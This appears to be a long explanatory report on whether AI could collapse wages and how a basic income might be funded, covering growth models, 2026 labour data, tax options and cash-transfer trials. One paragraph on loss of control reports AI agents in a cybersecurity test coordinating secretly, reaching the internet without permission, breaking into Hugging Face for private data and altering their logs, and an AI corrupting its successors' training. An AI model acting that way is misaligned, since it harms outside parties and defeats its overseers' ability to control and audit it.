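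This reply works well where people object mainly to the cost or the trouble, which covers much of the problem of disease, hunger and dirty energy. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity may lead readers to underrate it, because an electric motor couldn't help an owner redesign the factory, whereas AI might. The reply is much weaker where one person's gain is another's loss, as with scarce land, status or political power, because better planning also helps the opponents. A developer with AI lawyers, for example, would face residents who had them too. Some delays also exist to let people object, and voters may want to keep them as part of democracy.

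### Harms that an explosion could cause

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but they also describe three ways it could do great harm.

The world might not adapt in time to new dangers, such as engineered diseases, cyberattacks and sudden job losses, which would arrive sooner and closer together. In computer security, defenders could use the same AI as attackers and keep pace with them. Defence would be harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time. Everything that delays a malaria vaccine would delay this vaccine too.

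People might also lose control of the AI systems. As companies automate AI research, their staff have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues worry that an AI whose aims conflicted with its makers' could secretly corrupt the training of its successors. They give a smaller-scale example of systems escaping their limits, in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents communicated through an improvised message board, got on to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. More capable systems might keep running outside their makers' computers, where they would be hard to shut down. Chan and colleagues consider even human extinction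 possible.

The third danger is that a small group could gain too much power. Courts, rival companies and other countries can restrain someone only if that person can't outwit them all. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who foresaw this might attack first. A company or official with secret access to the best AI could use it to influence decision-makers. Rulers have always needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and automating those jobs would remove people who can refuse. Amodei's plan for peace carries some of this risk because it depends on a coalition of democracies using military superiority well. The coalition would use AI to gain that superiority, then share the benefits with countries that support it.

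Chan and colleagues are uncertain about all of this. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, giving governments time to respond. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow down dangerous technologies as well as useful ones. AI could speed up safety research, and if several countries and companies had similar systems, perhaps none would dominate. Chan and colleagues still want governments to prepare now, because they think ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun. They propose requiring AI companies to report how much of their research they have automated, and developing ways to slow or steer an explosion.

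## Whether people would still earn a living from work

Most people get their share of a country's wealth as pay. The usual argument for an AI-funded basic income is that machines will make pay collapse, however rich the country becomes. To test it, economists look at the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as land, buildings, machines and software. Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so pay can rise even while the labour share falls. If the labour share fell from 60 to 12 per cent while output per worker rose tenfold, average pay would double.

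A falling labour share would still make a country much more unequal, because a few people own most of the capital while nearly everyone can work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything.

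*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the main models of an economy that machines can run. In almost all of them, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but wages rise in some and fall in others. Showing that machines will be able to do everything is therefore not enough to show that wages will fall.

### Why automation can raise wages and then cut them

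*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as a collection of small tasks that the economy needs in combination. When machines take over a task, output rises, which pushes wages up by making the tasks that people still do more valuable. But the people who used to do that task move into the remaining ones, which pushes wages down by making labour there less scarce.

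The table applies their formulas to an economy with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5. It gives output and wages as multiples of their levels without machines.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11.0 | 1 | 9% |

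In one model, wages rise until machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks, then lose nearly all they had gained. Once machines can do more than 91 per cent, people are no scarcer than machines and earn the same as a machine that does the same work. The model also fits the past two centuries well, when wages rose along with automation, so that history is weak evidence that wages would not fall in the last stages of automation.

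Investment works against the fall. As long as some tasks need people, each extra machine makes those people more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the building of machines, and they simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise for ever, as output grows by about 2% a year |
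| AGI in 20 years | Every task | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task | They collapse after about three years |
| A burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

All four start with a labour share of 66 per cent. By their figures, the wage after a collapse is just over a third of its starting level, while an economy with full automation later grows by 18 per cent a year.

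The size of that fall is uncertain. Trammell and Korinek note that the same historical data fit versions of the model with quite different wages after full automation. The four simulations also leave out general improvements in technology. When Korinek and Suh let machines also do research, everyone's earnings rise, including wages. Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, has the opposite effect. If 10 per cent of income goes to the owners of that resource, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

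### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Suppose an AI can write 20 reports or teach 2 lessons in an hour of computing, while a person needs an hour for one report or one lesson. The person is half as productive as the AI at teaching but only a twentieth as productive at writing, so if computing is limited, the AI should write and the person should teach.

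So the person has a job, but a school can buy the same one-hour lesson from the AI for 50 cents and has no reason to pay a person much more than that, however rich the country has become. Teaching pays ten times as much as writing reports would, but a 40-hour week brings in only $20. American workers in private firms earned an average of $38.10 an hour in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026).

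The price of computing depends on what the chips could earn elsewhere. If medical research bid it up to $80 an hour, an AI lesson that used half an hour of computing would cost $40, and a human teacher could earn nearly that much for the same lesson. This is the best argument that comparative advantage protects wages, but it holds only while computing is scarce. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. At the same pace, it would match the world's 3.5 billion or so workers in roughly seven years, or later if AI needs more computing than a brain does.

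In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that AI can do any work if it has enough computing, and that computing keeps growing without limit. If only people did some essential kind of work, such as producing energy, their output could not keep up with everything else and would hold back the whole economy until firms put computing into that work too. In the long run, all essential work is therefore automated.

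People may keep some inessential work, such as hospitality or crafts, but their pay also stays below the cost of the computing that could replace them, because firms would automate the work if pay rose above that. Wages stop growing while output keeps growing with computing, so labour's share of income goes to zero.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. He argues that some of them could withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they would earn more there, the economy would not be using them efficiently.

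As he says, this works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone without AI would have to outbid AI companies for land, energy and buildings. Trammell and Korinek show how wages can fall when capital moves from the tools that people use into robots. This shift also largely reconciles Restrepo's results with those of Korinek and Suh. In the first table, the wage after full automation is the same as it would be with no machines at all, so workers lose the part of their pay that machines had added, which is most of it for a worker today.

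Whether 50 cents an hour is a living wage then depends on prices. If everything became 76 times cheaper, it would buy what $38 buys now. Machines could make clothes or entertainment that cheap much more easily than a flat in a large city, because they can't make more land there. Less than 5 per cent of income today goes to owners of natural resources, and Trammell and Korinek don't expect these resources to set a hard limit soon. But if machines can replace people perfectly and land stays scarce, wages in their model stagnate in the long run, even when technology improves people's work as fast as it improves machines.

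### Why pay might hold up

All these results assume that AI can replace people almost completely. If it remains a tool that needs a person, Growiec and colleagues expect labour to keep a stable share of income and AI's share to shrink towards zero. Wages could also do well if robots were good but imperfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek compare this to immigration. Newcomers with different skills can lower pay in the occupations they enter, but total pay for the existing population rises once investment has caught up.

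New kinds of work have often replaced old ones. Web development, for example, did not exist a century ago. This will probably continue for some time, but the pattern has a limit, according to Trammell and Korinek, because people have a finite set of abilities. A machine that had all of them could do the new jobs too.

Demand for work that people want done by humans might last longer. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. If output grew tenfold and people spent a tenth of the new total on services that only humans could provide, that spending would equal all of today's output, and workers would earn more than they do now.

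Restrepo doubts that the preference is so strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. The example is persuasive for medicine, but less so for sport or religion, where the human is part of what people are paying for. Even there, the money may not reach many people. Millions still follow human chess although computers play better, and few players make a living from it.

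Law and habit could also reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that wages would keep growing if there were enough of them, even if machines could do everything. In their model, deliberately slowing automation would also help workers, but it would sacrifice an increasing fraction of output. Firms may be slow to adopt AI anyway, since they have to reorganise their work around it. That would delay a fall in wages and give governments more time, but it wouldn't change where wages end up.

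### The evidence of 2026

Researchers have found no general fall in the demand for workers so far. The strongest sign of harm concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare jobs that AI could affect a lot with jobs it could affect little. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs.

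*The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment in this age group has fallen by 11 per cent in the most exposed jobs and risen by 10 per cent in the least exposed. The gap was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers in the same jobs show no comparable loss, and the decline appears only where firms use AI to do the work rather than to help people do it.

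Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that something else did. In American unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025, the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off afterwards. The rise followed interest rates closely, and once they allowed for interest rates, they found no significant extra effect in the period after ChatGPT. In 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, they also found that graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs less often than earlier classes.

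The study is a good reason not to blame AI for everything that happened after November 2022. It is less useful for 2026, because its job histories stop in December 2024 and its insurance records miss many new graduates, who may not qualify for benefits. Interest rates have fallen from their 2023 peak, but the gap for young workers has kept widening. The most likely explanation is that higher interest rates began the decline and AI has since added to it.

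Studies of AI's effect on earnings have had mixed results. Frank and colleagues cite a Danish study that found no measurable effect, even in workplaces where nearly everyone used chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of an online freelancing platform, where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24 per cent.

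Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are hard to interpret. The *Challenger Report* (2026), from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counted 87,714 announced cuts that American employers attributed to AI from January to May, including 38,579 in May. The total reached 142,393 by the end of November, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). The monthly average fell from about 17,500 in January to May to about 9,100 in June to November, although November was high again at 20,992.

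The full total is less than one in a thousand American jobs. Employers may not carry out these planned cuts, and blaming AI can sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales. An employer may also cut staff to pay for AI that doesn't yet do their work. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said of April's cuts that AI was replacing the money for those jobs, whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves (CME Group, 2026).

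Hiring was weak in the wider US labour market, but the market was strong in other ways. *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4 per cent in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. The labour force also shrank by 178,000, which economists blame mainly on retirements and the crackdown on immigration. Spending on AI created jobs in factories and construction. *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person in October, but that young Americans were virtually locked out of the labour market.

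### What a collapse in the demand for workers would look like

In a recession firms need fewer workers because they sell less. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, firms would sell more while paying less for labour, so output and pay would move apart:

| | Recession | Collapse in the demand for workers | United States, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Falls | Grows faster than usual | Growing at 4.3% a year |
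| Output per hour | Changes little | Grows faster and faster | Up 2.1% in a year |
| Pay after inflation | Weak for a year or two | Falls for years in many occupations | Down by just under 1% in a year |
| Openings per unemployed person | Drop, then recover | Drop and stay low | 1.09 |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Lose jobs along with others | Lose jobs or take large pay cuts | No comparable loss |

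The fall in real pay is the figure that comes closest to a collapse. Wages rose by 3 per cent in the year to November, while prices rose by 3.8 per cent in the year to October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But inflation was rising at the time, and pay often lags behind it.

The unemployment rate might not show a collapse in employment, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better guide, since few people that age retire. In a collapse, the labour share, already at its lowest on record in American business, would also have to fall much faster than it has so far. If output grew by 10 per cent in a year and total pay didn't grow, the labour share would drop from 53 to 48 per cent.

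National average pay might not reflect the first falls in pay. Restrepo distinguishes two ways automation could proceed. If computing is scarce, firms automate each task gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, pay in an occupation falls suddenly when AI learns the last task that only its workers could do. Meanwhile, people whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn large premiums, which would hold up the average.

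A rising average wage would also be little assurance that pay would not fall later. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with σ at 0.2, total pay rises faster and faster until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. It then falls by about 85 per cent by the time they can do 91 per cent.

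## What a basic income would cost and who could pay

If pay collapsed like this, a basic income could replace part of it, but the government would have to fund it every year, mostly from sources other than wages. The usual example is $1,000 a month for every American. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in Semafor that this would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget.

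Paying everyone in full would cost more than that. The Census Bureau puts the population at 341.8 million, and $12,000 each comes to $4.1 trillion. According to CBO (2026), the Congressional Budget Office, federal spending in 2026 will be $7.4 trillion, or 23.3 per cent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $31.8 trillion. The cost depends a good deal on what children get:

| Yearly payment | Cost | Share of GDP |
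|---|---|---|
| $12,000 for everyone | $4.1 trillion | 12.9% |
| $12,000 for adults, $6,000 for children | $3.7 trillion | 11.5% |
| $12,000 for adults only | $3.2 trillion | 10.1% |

Bourne's figure therefore fits a scheme that pays half as much for children. Federal revenue is 17.5 per cent of GDP, and the government already borrows another 5.8 per cent. To pay everyone the full amount from new taxes, it would have to increase its revenue by nearly three quarters.

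### Gross and net cost

These are gross costs, the sum of all the payments. *The Cost of Basic Income* (Widerquist, 2017) calls the gross cost "not-very-meaningful" because a government that pays everyone also taxes most of them to fund it. Someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no better or worse off. The net cost counts only the money that moves from some people to others.

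Widerquist estimated the cost of paying $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child, with a new 50 per cent tax on other income. A single adult with no other income keeps the whole $12,000. One who earns $10,000 pays $5,000 in tax and gains $7,000. At $24,000 the tax cancels the payment. The gains of everyone below the break-even point add up to a net cost of $539 billion a year, about a sixth of the gross cost of $3.4 trillion. Widerquist used average incomes for broad groups of households. A later calculation for the same year, using the records of individual households, gave about $675 billion, a fifth of the gross cost. *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom* (Widerquist and Arndt, 2023) put the net cost of a roughly poverty-level scheme at £45 billion, or 2 per cent of GDP.

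The new tax would come on top of existing ones, so many low-paid people would keep less than half of any extra earnings. The net cost is also low only because most adults have other income. A worker earning $24,000 adds nothing to the net cost, but would add $12,000 after losing that job to AI. If wages fell towards zero, the net cost of covering people who own little would rise towards the gross cost. Widerquist's figure is therefore good evidence that the United States could afford a basic income now, but a poor estimate of the cost in the future that AI executives describe.

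### What growth does to the bill

Economic growth would make the same payment easier to afford. The table assumes that the payment keeps up with prices and that the population stays the same:

| Growth each year for ten years | Cost of $12,000 each, as a share of GDP | What 12.9% of GDP would pay each person |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.6% | $14,600 |
| 10% | 5.0% | $31,100 |
| 20% | 2.1% | $74,300 |

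CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts average growth of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036, which is close to the first row. The last row corresponds to Musk's "universal high income", which he wants the federal government to pay in regular cheques. Paying everyone $74,300 today would take 80 per cent of GDP, so his proposal depends on explosive growth that many economists doubt.

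The middle column overstates how much growth helps. The payment becomes cheap because it falls behind other incomes, and land and other scarce things may cost more in a richer country. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed sum would soon become irrelevant and suggest tying it to output or the capital stock. If the payment rises as fast as GDP, growth doesn't reduce its share of GDP.

The government also has to be able to tax the growth. If labour's share of income falls, taxes on wages bring in less, and taxes on capital have to bring in more. Suppose capital receives 47 per cent of national income, roughly what remains in American business after labour's 53 per cent. An extra tax of 27 per cent on all of it would pay for $12,000 each. If capital received 80 per cent, a tax of 16 per cent would be enough. These rates would be enough only if owners didn't avoid the tax, and the government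 would also have to replace the lost revenue from wage taxes.

### Nayebi's threshold

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asks how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund a basic income without new taxes or new jobs. The budget balances if

public share × (1 − running costs) × capital's share of GDP ≥ cost of the basic income as a share of GDP

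Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, uses these inputs for the United States:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the basic income | 11% of GDP | $12,000 for each adult |
| Public share of AI profits | 14.5% | What companies actually pay in federal corporate tax |
| Running costs | 60% of AI income | A report that OpenAI's gross margin is about 40% |
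| Tasks that machines do | 42% | A survey's forecast for 2027 |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.66 | The middle of published estimates |

AI's capability, γ (gamma), is its productivity compared with existing automation. In the model, capital's share of income grows in proportion to γ^(1/σ), or roughly γ^1.5, so more capable AI leaves more profit to tax. Nayebi concludes that AI five to six times as productive as existing automation would be enough to fund a basic income. Assuming γ was 1 in 2025, AI would reach that level by about 2028 if γ doubles every year, or in about 2052 if it doubles every ten years.

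This conclusion fails on Nayebi's own inputs. Out of every $100 of capital income, $60 goes on running costs and the public gets 14.5 per cent of the other $40, which is $5.80. To fund 11 per cent of GDP at that rate, capital would have to earn 190 per cent of GDP. It can't earn more than 100 per cent, and the formula passes that limit when γ is a little under 4.

A basic income could work if the public received a larger share of the profits. If that share were a third and running costs took half of AI income, capital would need to receive 66 per cent of GDP, which is possible in a heavily automated economy. Nayebi's threshold in that case is about 3. But if running costs then rose to 75 per cent, capital would need 132 per cent of GDP, and the scheme would fail again. Present corporate tax revenue also pays for other things, so a government that spent it on a basic income would have to cut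 those or borrow more.

Competition makes a basic income harder to fund. If only one or a few companies sell AI, prices stay well above costs and leave large profits to tax. As more companies enter, prices fall and customers get the benefit instead. Nayebi finds that the threshold rises steeply between one company and about five, then levels off beyond ten. A government that relied on AI profits for its basic income would therefore have a reason to protect monopolies. Cheaper AI would also help the public, but people with no income would still need money for rent.

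The model also treats AI oddly. When σ is below 1, making machines more productive normally lowers their share of income, as with computers. To avoid this, Nayebi lets γ increase the weight of automated tasks in the economy rather than the productivity of the machines. In this case, that raises capital's share but lowers the output of any given set of machines and workers, so greater "capability" in the model makes a country poorer. The figure of five to six times is not reliable, but the budget condition is still useful because any scheme of this kind needs capital to earn a large share of income and the public to get a large part of it.

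### What governments could tax

Growiec and colleagues compare taxes by asking which kind of income will last. They expect that once AI can do all essential work, chips, robots and other physical capital would earn nearly all income, because they would be scarce while software can be copied onto any chip.

| Tax on | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital, including chips and robots | It reaches the income that grows as wages shrink | Owners can move capital abroad or disguise their profits |
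| AI use, for example each token | It can raise money early from a few companies | Software's share of income shrinks towards zero in the long run |
| Consumption | It does little to discourage investment | It takes a larger share from poor households, and misses output that AI systems use up themselves |
| Land and energy | Land can't move, and electricity is easy to meter | The income from natural resources is small |
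| Permits to build chips and robots | Companies pay before they build, so evasion is harder | Countries have to agree on limits and check them |

One weakness of land and energy taxes is that they would raise too little. Natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, so even a 100 per cent tax on those earnings wouldn't cover a payment that costs 12.9 per cent of GDP.

Amodei's two suggestions both belong in the first row. BIEN quotes him as saying that governments could tax "relevant companies" or raise the tax on capital gains, the profit people make when they sell shares or other assets. A capital gains tax would miss an owner who never sold their AI shares. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 suggested several taxes, according to Fortune (2026), including higher taxes on corporate income and on the largest capital gains, a possible levy on lasting profits from AI, and taxes related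 to automated labour.

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, proposed an "AI Dividend" while running for Congress. According to Semafor, direct payments to Americans would start automatically when certain economic triggers were met, and the money would come from a tax on tokens and from government stakes in the leading AI companies. Bores also wants to reduce companies' tax deductions for AI investment that reduces work for people.

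The token tax alone would probably raise little. If Americans spent 3 per cent of GDP on AI services, a 20 per cent tax would bring in 0.6 per cent of GDP, or about $47 a month for each person. The triggers address Bourne's objection that it is fruitless to debate a large new entitlement for a jobs crisis that hasn't happened, but lawmakers would have to choose the right ones. In November 2026 American unemployment fell even though employers cut jobs, so a trigger based on unemployment could miss a decline in work.

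### Cash or a share of the machines

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026), two economists at Epoch AI, rank the main schemes by how much control each gives people over the machines that produce most of the income. Of the three main options, cash gives the least control, a state fund gives more, and personal shareholdings give the most.

| Scheme | What each person gets | Control over capital |
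|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | Only a vote for the lawmakers who tax and regulate companies |
| Public wealth fund | Usually a dividend from shares that the state owns | The state votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and dividends | Each person votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic services | Free housing, food or care | None |
| Universal basic compute | A share of computing power to use or sell | Control over how some chips are used, but not over the company |

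(Universal basic compute is not on Trammell and Ho's list. Its place here follows from how Altman describes it.)

Governments may have treated people well partly because they needed them, so control might matter. In the industrial age, workers could strike, and employers benefited from a healthy and educated workforce. If machines did all the work, people living on a basic income could not threaten to strike, and the wealthy might stop supporting them. Trammell and Ho think this view may be too pessimistic. Rich countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour they don't value highly, and this could continue.

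People who wanted more security could also buy shares with their cash. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out shares anyway: many people might save too little, a large fund could invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, and broad ownership could protect everyone by stopping a few owners from gaining too much power. As an extreme option, they imagine giving citizens switches that could shut down some of the machines, much as striking workers can. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous.

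Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital for a different reason. A tax on capital leaves the same few people owning it, which gives them reason to evade the tax or lobby for smaller payments. Shares given to everyone would automatically grow in value with the economy. But people must not be able to sell them, or a few owners could end up with them again. That restriction takes away much of the freedom that makes cash attractive, and a family might want to sell in an emergency.

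Altman has moved along this scale. In 2021 he proposed an "American Equity Fund". Large companies would hand over 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares each year, landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash, and every adult citizen would receive some of both. He estimated that this would be worth about $13,500 a year to each adult after a decade. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* describes his 2024 idea of universal basic compute, under which people could use their share of the computing power, resell it or give it to cancer researchers. Weeks reports that Altman lost some of his faith in cash payments in 2026 and now wants "collective ownership" of compute, company shares or something else.

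A person who needs to pay rent would have to sell a share of compute, at a price that could fall as chips improve. Weeks also worries that such private schemes would make citizens dependent on companies, and thinks real redistribution needs laws and progressive taxes.

Altman's company has also proposed a public wealth fund that would pay dividends to citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). If the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, it would need about $102 trillion, more than three times GDP, to give every American $12,000. By comparison, Nayebi cites a value of $68 trillion for all the country's private buildings, machines and other fixed assets.

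The ownership stakes under discussion are much smaller. Ma (2026), in *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income*, mentions a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $146 per American, and a 4 per cent payout would give each person about $6 a year. The former US labour secretary Robert Reich suggests, among other options, a fund that owns half of all AI shares. Taxpayers would bear the cost if a government bought such a stake, and the present shareholders would bear it if the government took the stake without paying.

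### Countries that own no AI companies

All these schemes are easier for a country where the companies are based. In other countries, much of the income from AI may go to foreign owners. Growiec and colleagues point out that this could make incomes within those countries more equal, but only by leaving them with less income to share.

Such a country could still tax sales. A tax on consumption or tokens applies where the customer is, even if the data centre is abroad. One proposal in the survey would base companies' contributions to a shared fund on their domestic sales. If a country spent 3 per cent of its GDP on foreign AI, a 20 per cent tax would again raise 0.6 per cent of GDP. A much higher rate would make AI expensive for the country's own firms and might persuade suppliers to leave. International agreements would help, because a company can threaten to leave one country much more easily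 than all of them.

A country can also own AI without producing it. A public fund can buy shares in foreign AI companies and collect dividends from their worldwide profits. The best time to buy is before everyone expects those companies to take over much of the world's work, because after that the share price would already include the future profits. Countries with large savings could do this, but most poor countries couldn't buy enough to matter.

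Poor countries would need money from abroad, though less than the American figures suggest. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries where half of the world's poor live. It estimates that targeted payments could cut the poverty rate there from 12 per cent to 1 per cent for $170 billion a year, 19 per cent of what a universal basic income would cost. Doubling this to cover the other half gives about $340 billion, a twelfth of the cost of paying every American $12,000. The paper puts the worldwide cost at roughly 0.3 per cent of global GDP. Rich countries could afford that without AI, but their governments would have to tax their own citizens to pay people abroad, and no international body can make them do it.

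## What happened when people were given regular cash

The cost of a basic income depends partly on whether people keep working once they receive it, because those who stop pay less tax. Researchers have tested whether people keep working by giving some people regular cash and comparing them with similar people who got little or nothing. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, which provides a longer record than the experiments.

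| Place and years | Who got the money | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Texas, 2020–23 | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 4.1 points fewer in work |
| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in the chosen villages | $22.50 a month for 12 years | No change in total work |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 people aged 21 to 40 living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No clear change in employment, slightly shorter hours |
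| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | Little or no change |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Almost every resident | A yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 | No change in employment, more part-time work |

Only the schemes in Kenya and Alaska paid everyone in a place, as a basic income would. The others paid a chosen group, an arrangement Americans usually call a guaranteed income.

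### Work in the American trials

Sam Altman helped fund the OpenResearch study, a trial in Illinois and Texas. A lottery decided which participants got $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000, the control group, got $50. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) reports that the larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their income excluding the payments was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less.

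The recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. They spent no more time on childcare, exercise or looking for work. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months, but the jobs they found were no better, even by detailed measures of working conditions. Supporters of cash payments had hoped that people would hold out for better jobs. Recipients grew more interested in starting a business but didn't start noticeably more businesses. They felt better than the control group in the first year but not in the second or third. A companion paper found few significant effects on health.

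The measured fall in employment depends on the data source. It was 2.3 percentage points in surveys, 6.6 points in employers' reports to the state, and 4.1 points when the two were combined. Employers' reports miss some casual work, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into it. Most other American pilots rely on surveys alone, so they may understate any fall.

Cities and charities ran many such pilots over the same years. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 that began between 2017 and 2025. Of these, 30 assigned the money at random and published results on employment. On average, their recipients were 0.8 percentage points more likely to have a job than the control groups. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, they were 3.2 percentage points less likely.

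Chance probably explains much of the difference between pilots. The typical pilot had about 150 recipients and 175 people in its control group. With groups that small, chance alone can move the result by about 11 points in either direction, and the published results run from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. Pilots also lost an average of 37 per cent of their participants. The average of 0.8 gives a pilot with 100 recipients as much weight as the one in Los Angeles, which had 3,202. Weighting each pilot by its number of recipients changes the average to a fall of about 0.4 points. That figure isn't reliable either, because the Los Angeles pilot lost 55 per cent of its sample.

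The Economic Security Project concludes in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) that cash strengthens employment. It reviewed more than 40 pilots and bases this partly on a substantial rise in full-time work in nearly 60 per cent of them. The group funded some of the early pilots, and its evidence includes recipients' own accounts and programmes that didn't assign the money at random. Without a good control group, a rise in work may only reflect employers hiring again after the pandemic.

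Judging by the best trials, unconditional cash probably does reduce work in the United States, but only modestly. University of Chicago Urban Labs picked out three trials as the most rigorous: OpenResearch; Baby's First Years, which paid new mothers $333 a month; and the Compton Pledge in California, which paid about $450 a month. By Corinth and Mayhew's figures, employment fell by 4 percentage points in OpenResearch, 5 in the Compton Pledge and 1 in Baby's First Years, where the fall was too small to distinguish from zero.

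### Germany and Finland

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no change in employment in the German trial. With only 107 recipients, the trial could rule out only changes of more than 5 percentage points, so it could have missed a fall as large as the American one. Weekly working hours fell by about 1.3 in both the German trial and the American surveys. About 3 per cent of the German recipients moved to part-time work, and enrolment in training or education rose by a similar amount.

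The two trials differ much more on wellbeing. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) combined mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose into one index. Recipients scored 0.38 standard deviations above the control group, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 65th percentile. Eighteen months after the last payment, the gap was still 0.36. Recipients had saved more than a third of the money, spent more time with friends and felt more in control of their lives.

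Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German payments did more because they gave each person more freedom. Every German recipient lived alone at the start and had the whole €1,200, while the American $1,000 went into households of three people on average, or about $333 each. The Germans also started out better off. About 94 per cent had paid work, compared with 58 per cent of the Americans, and Germany has nearly universal health insurance, so recipients had fewer urgent bills. A 2024 review of such trials, *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty-related outcomes in high-income countries*, offers some support, finding that payments larger than ordinary social assistance may improve life satisfaction, though the evidence for each type of scheme is limited.

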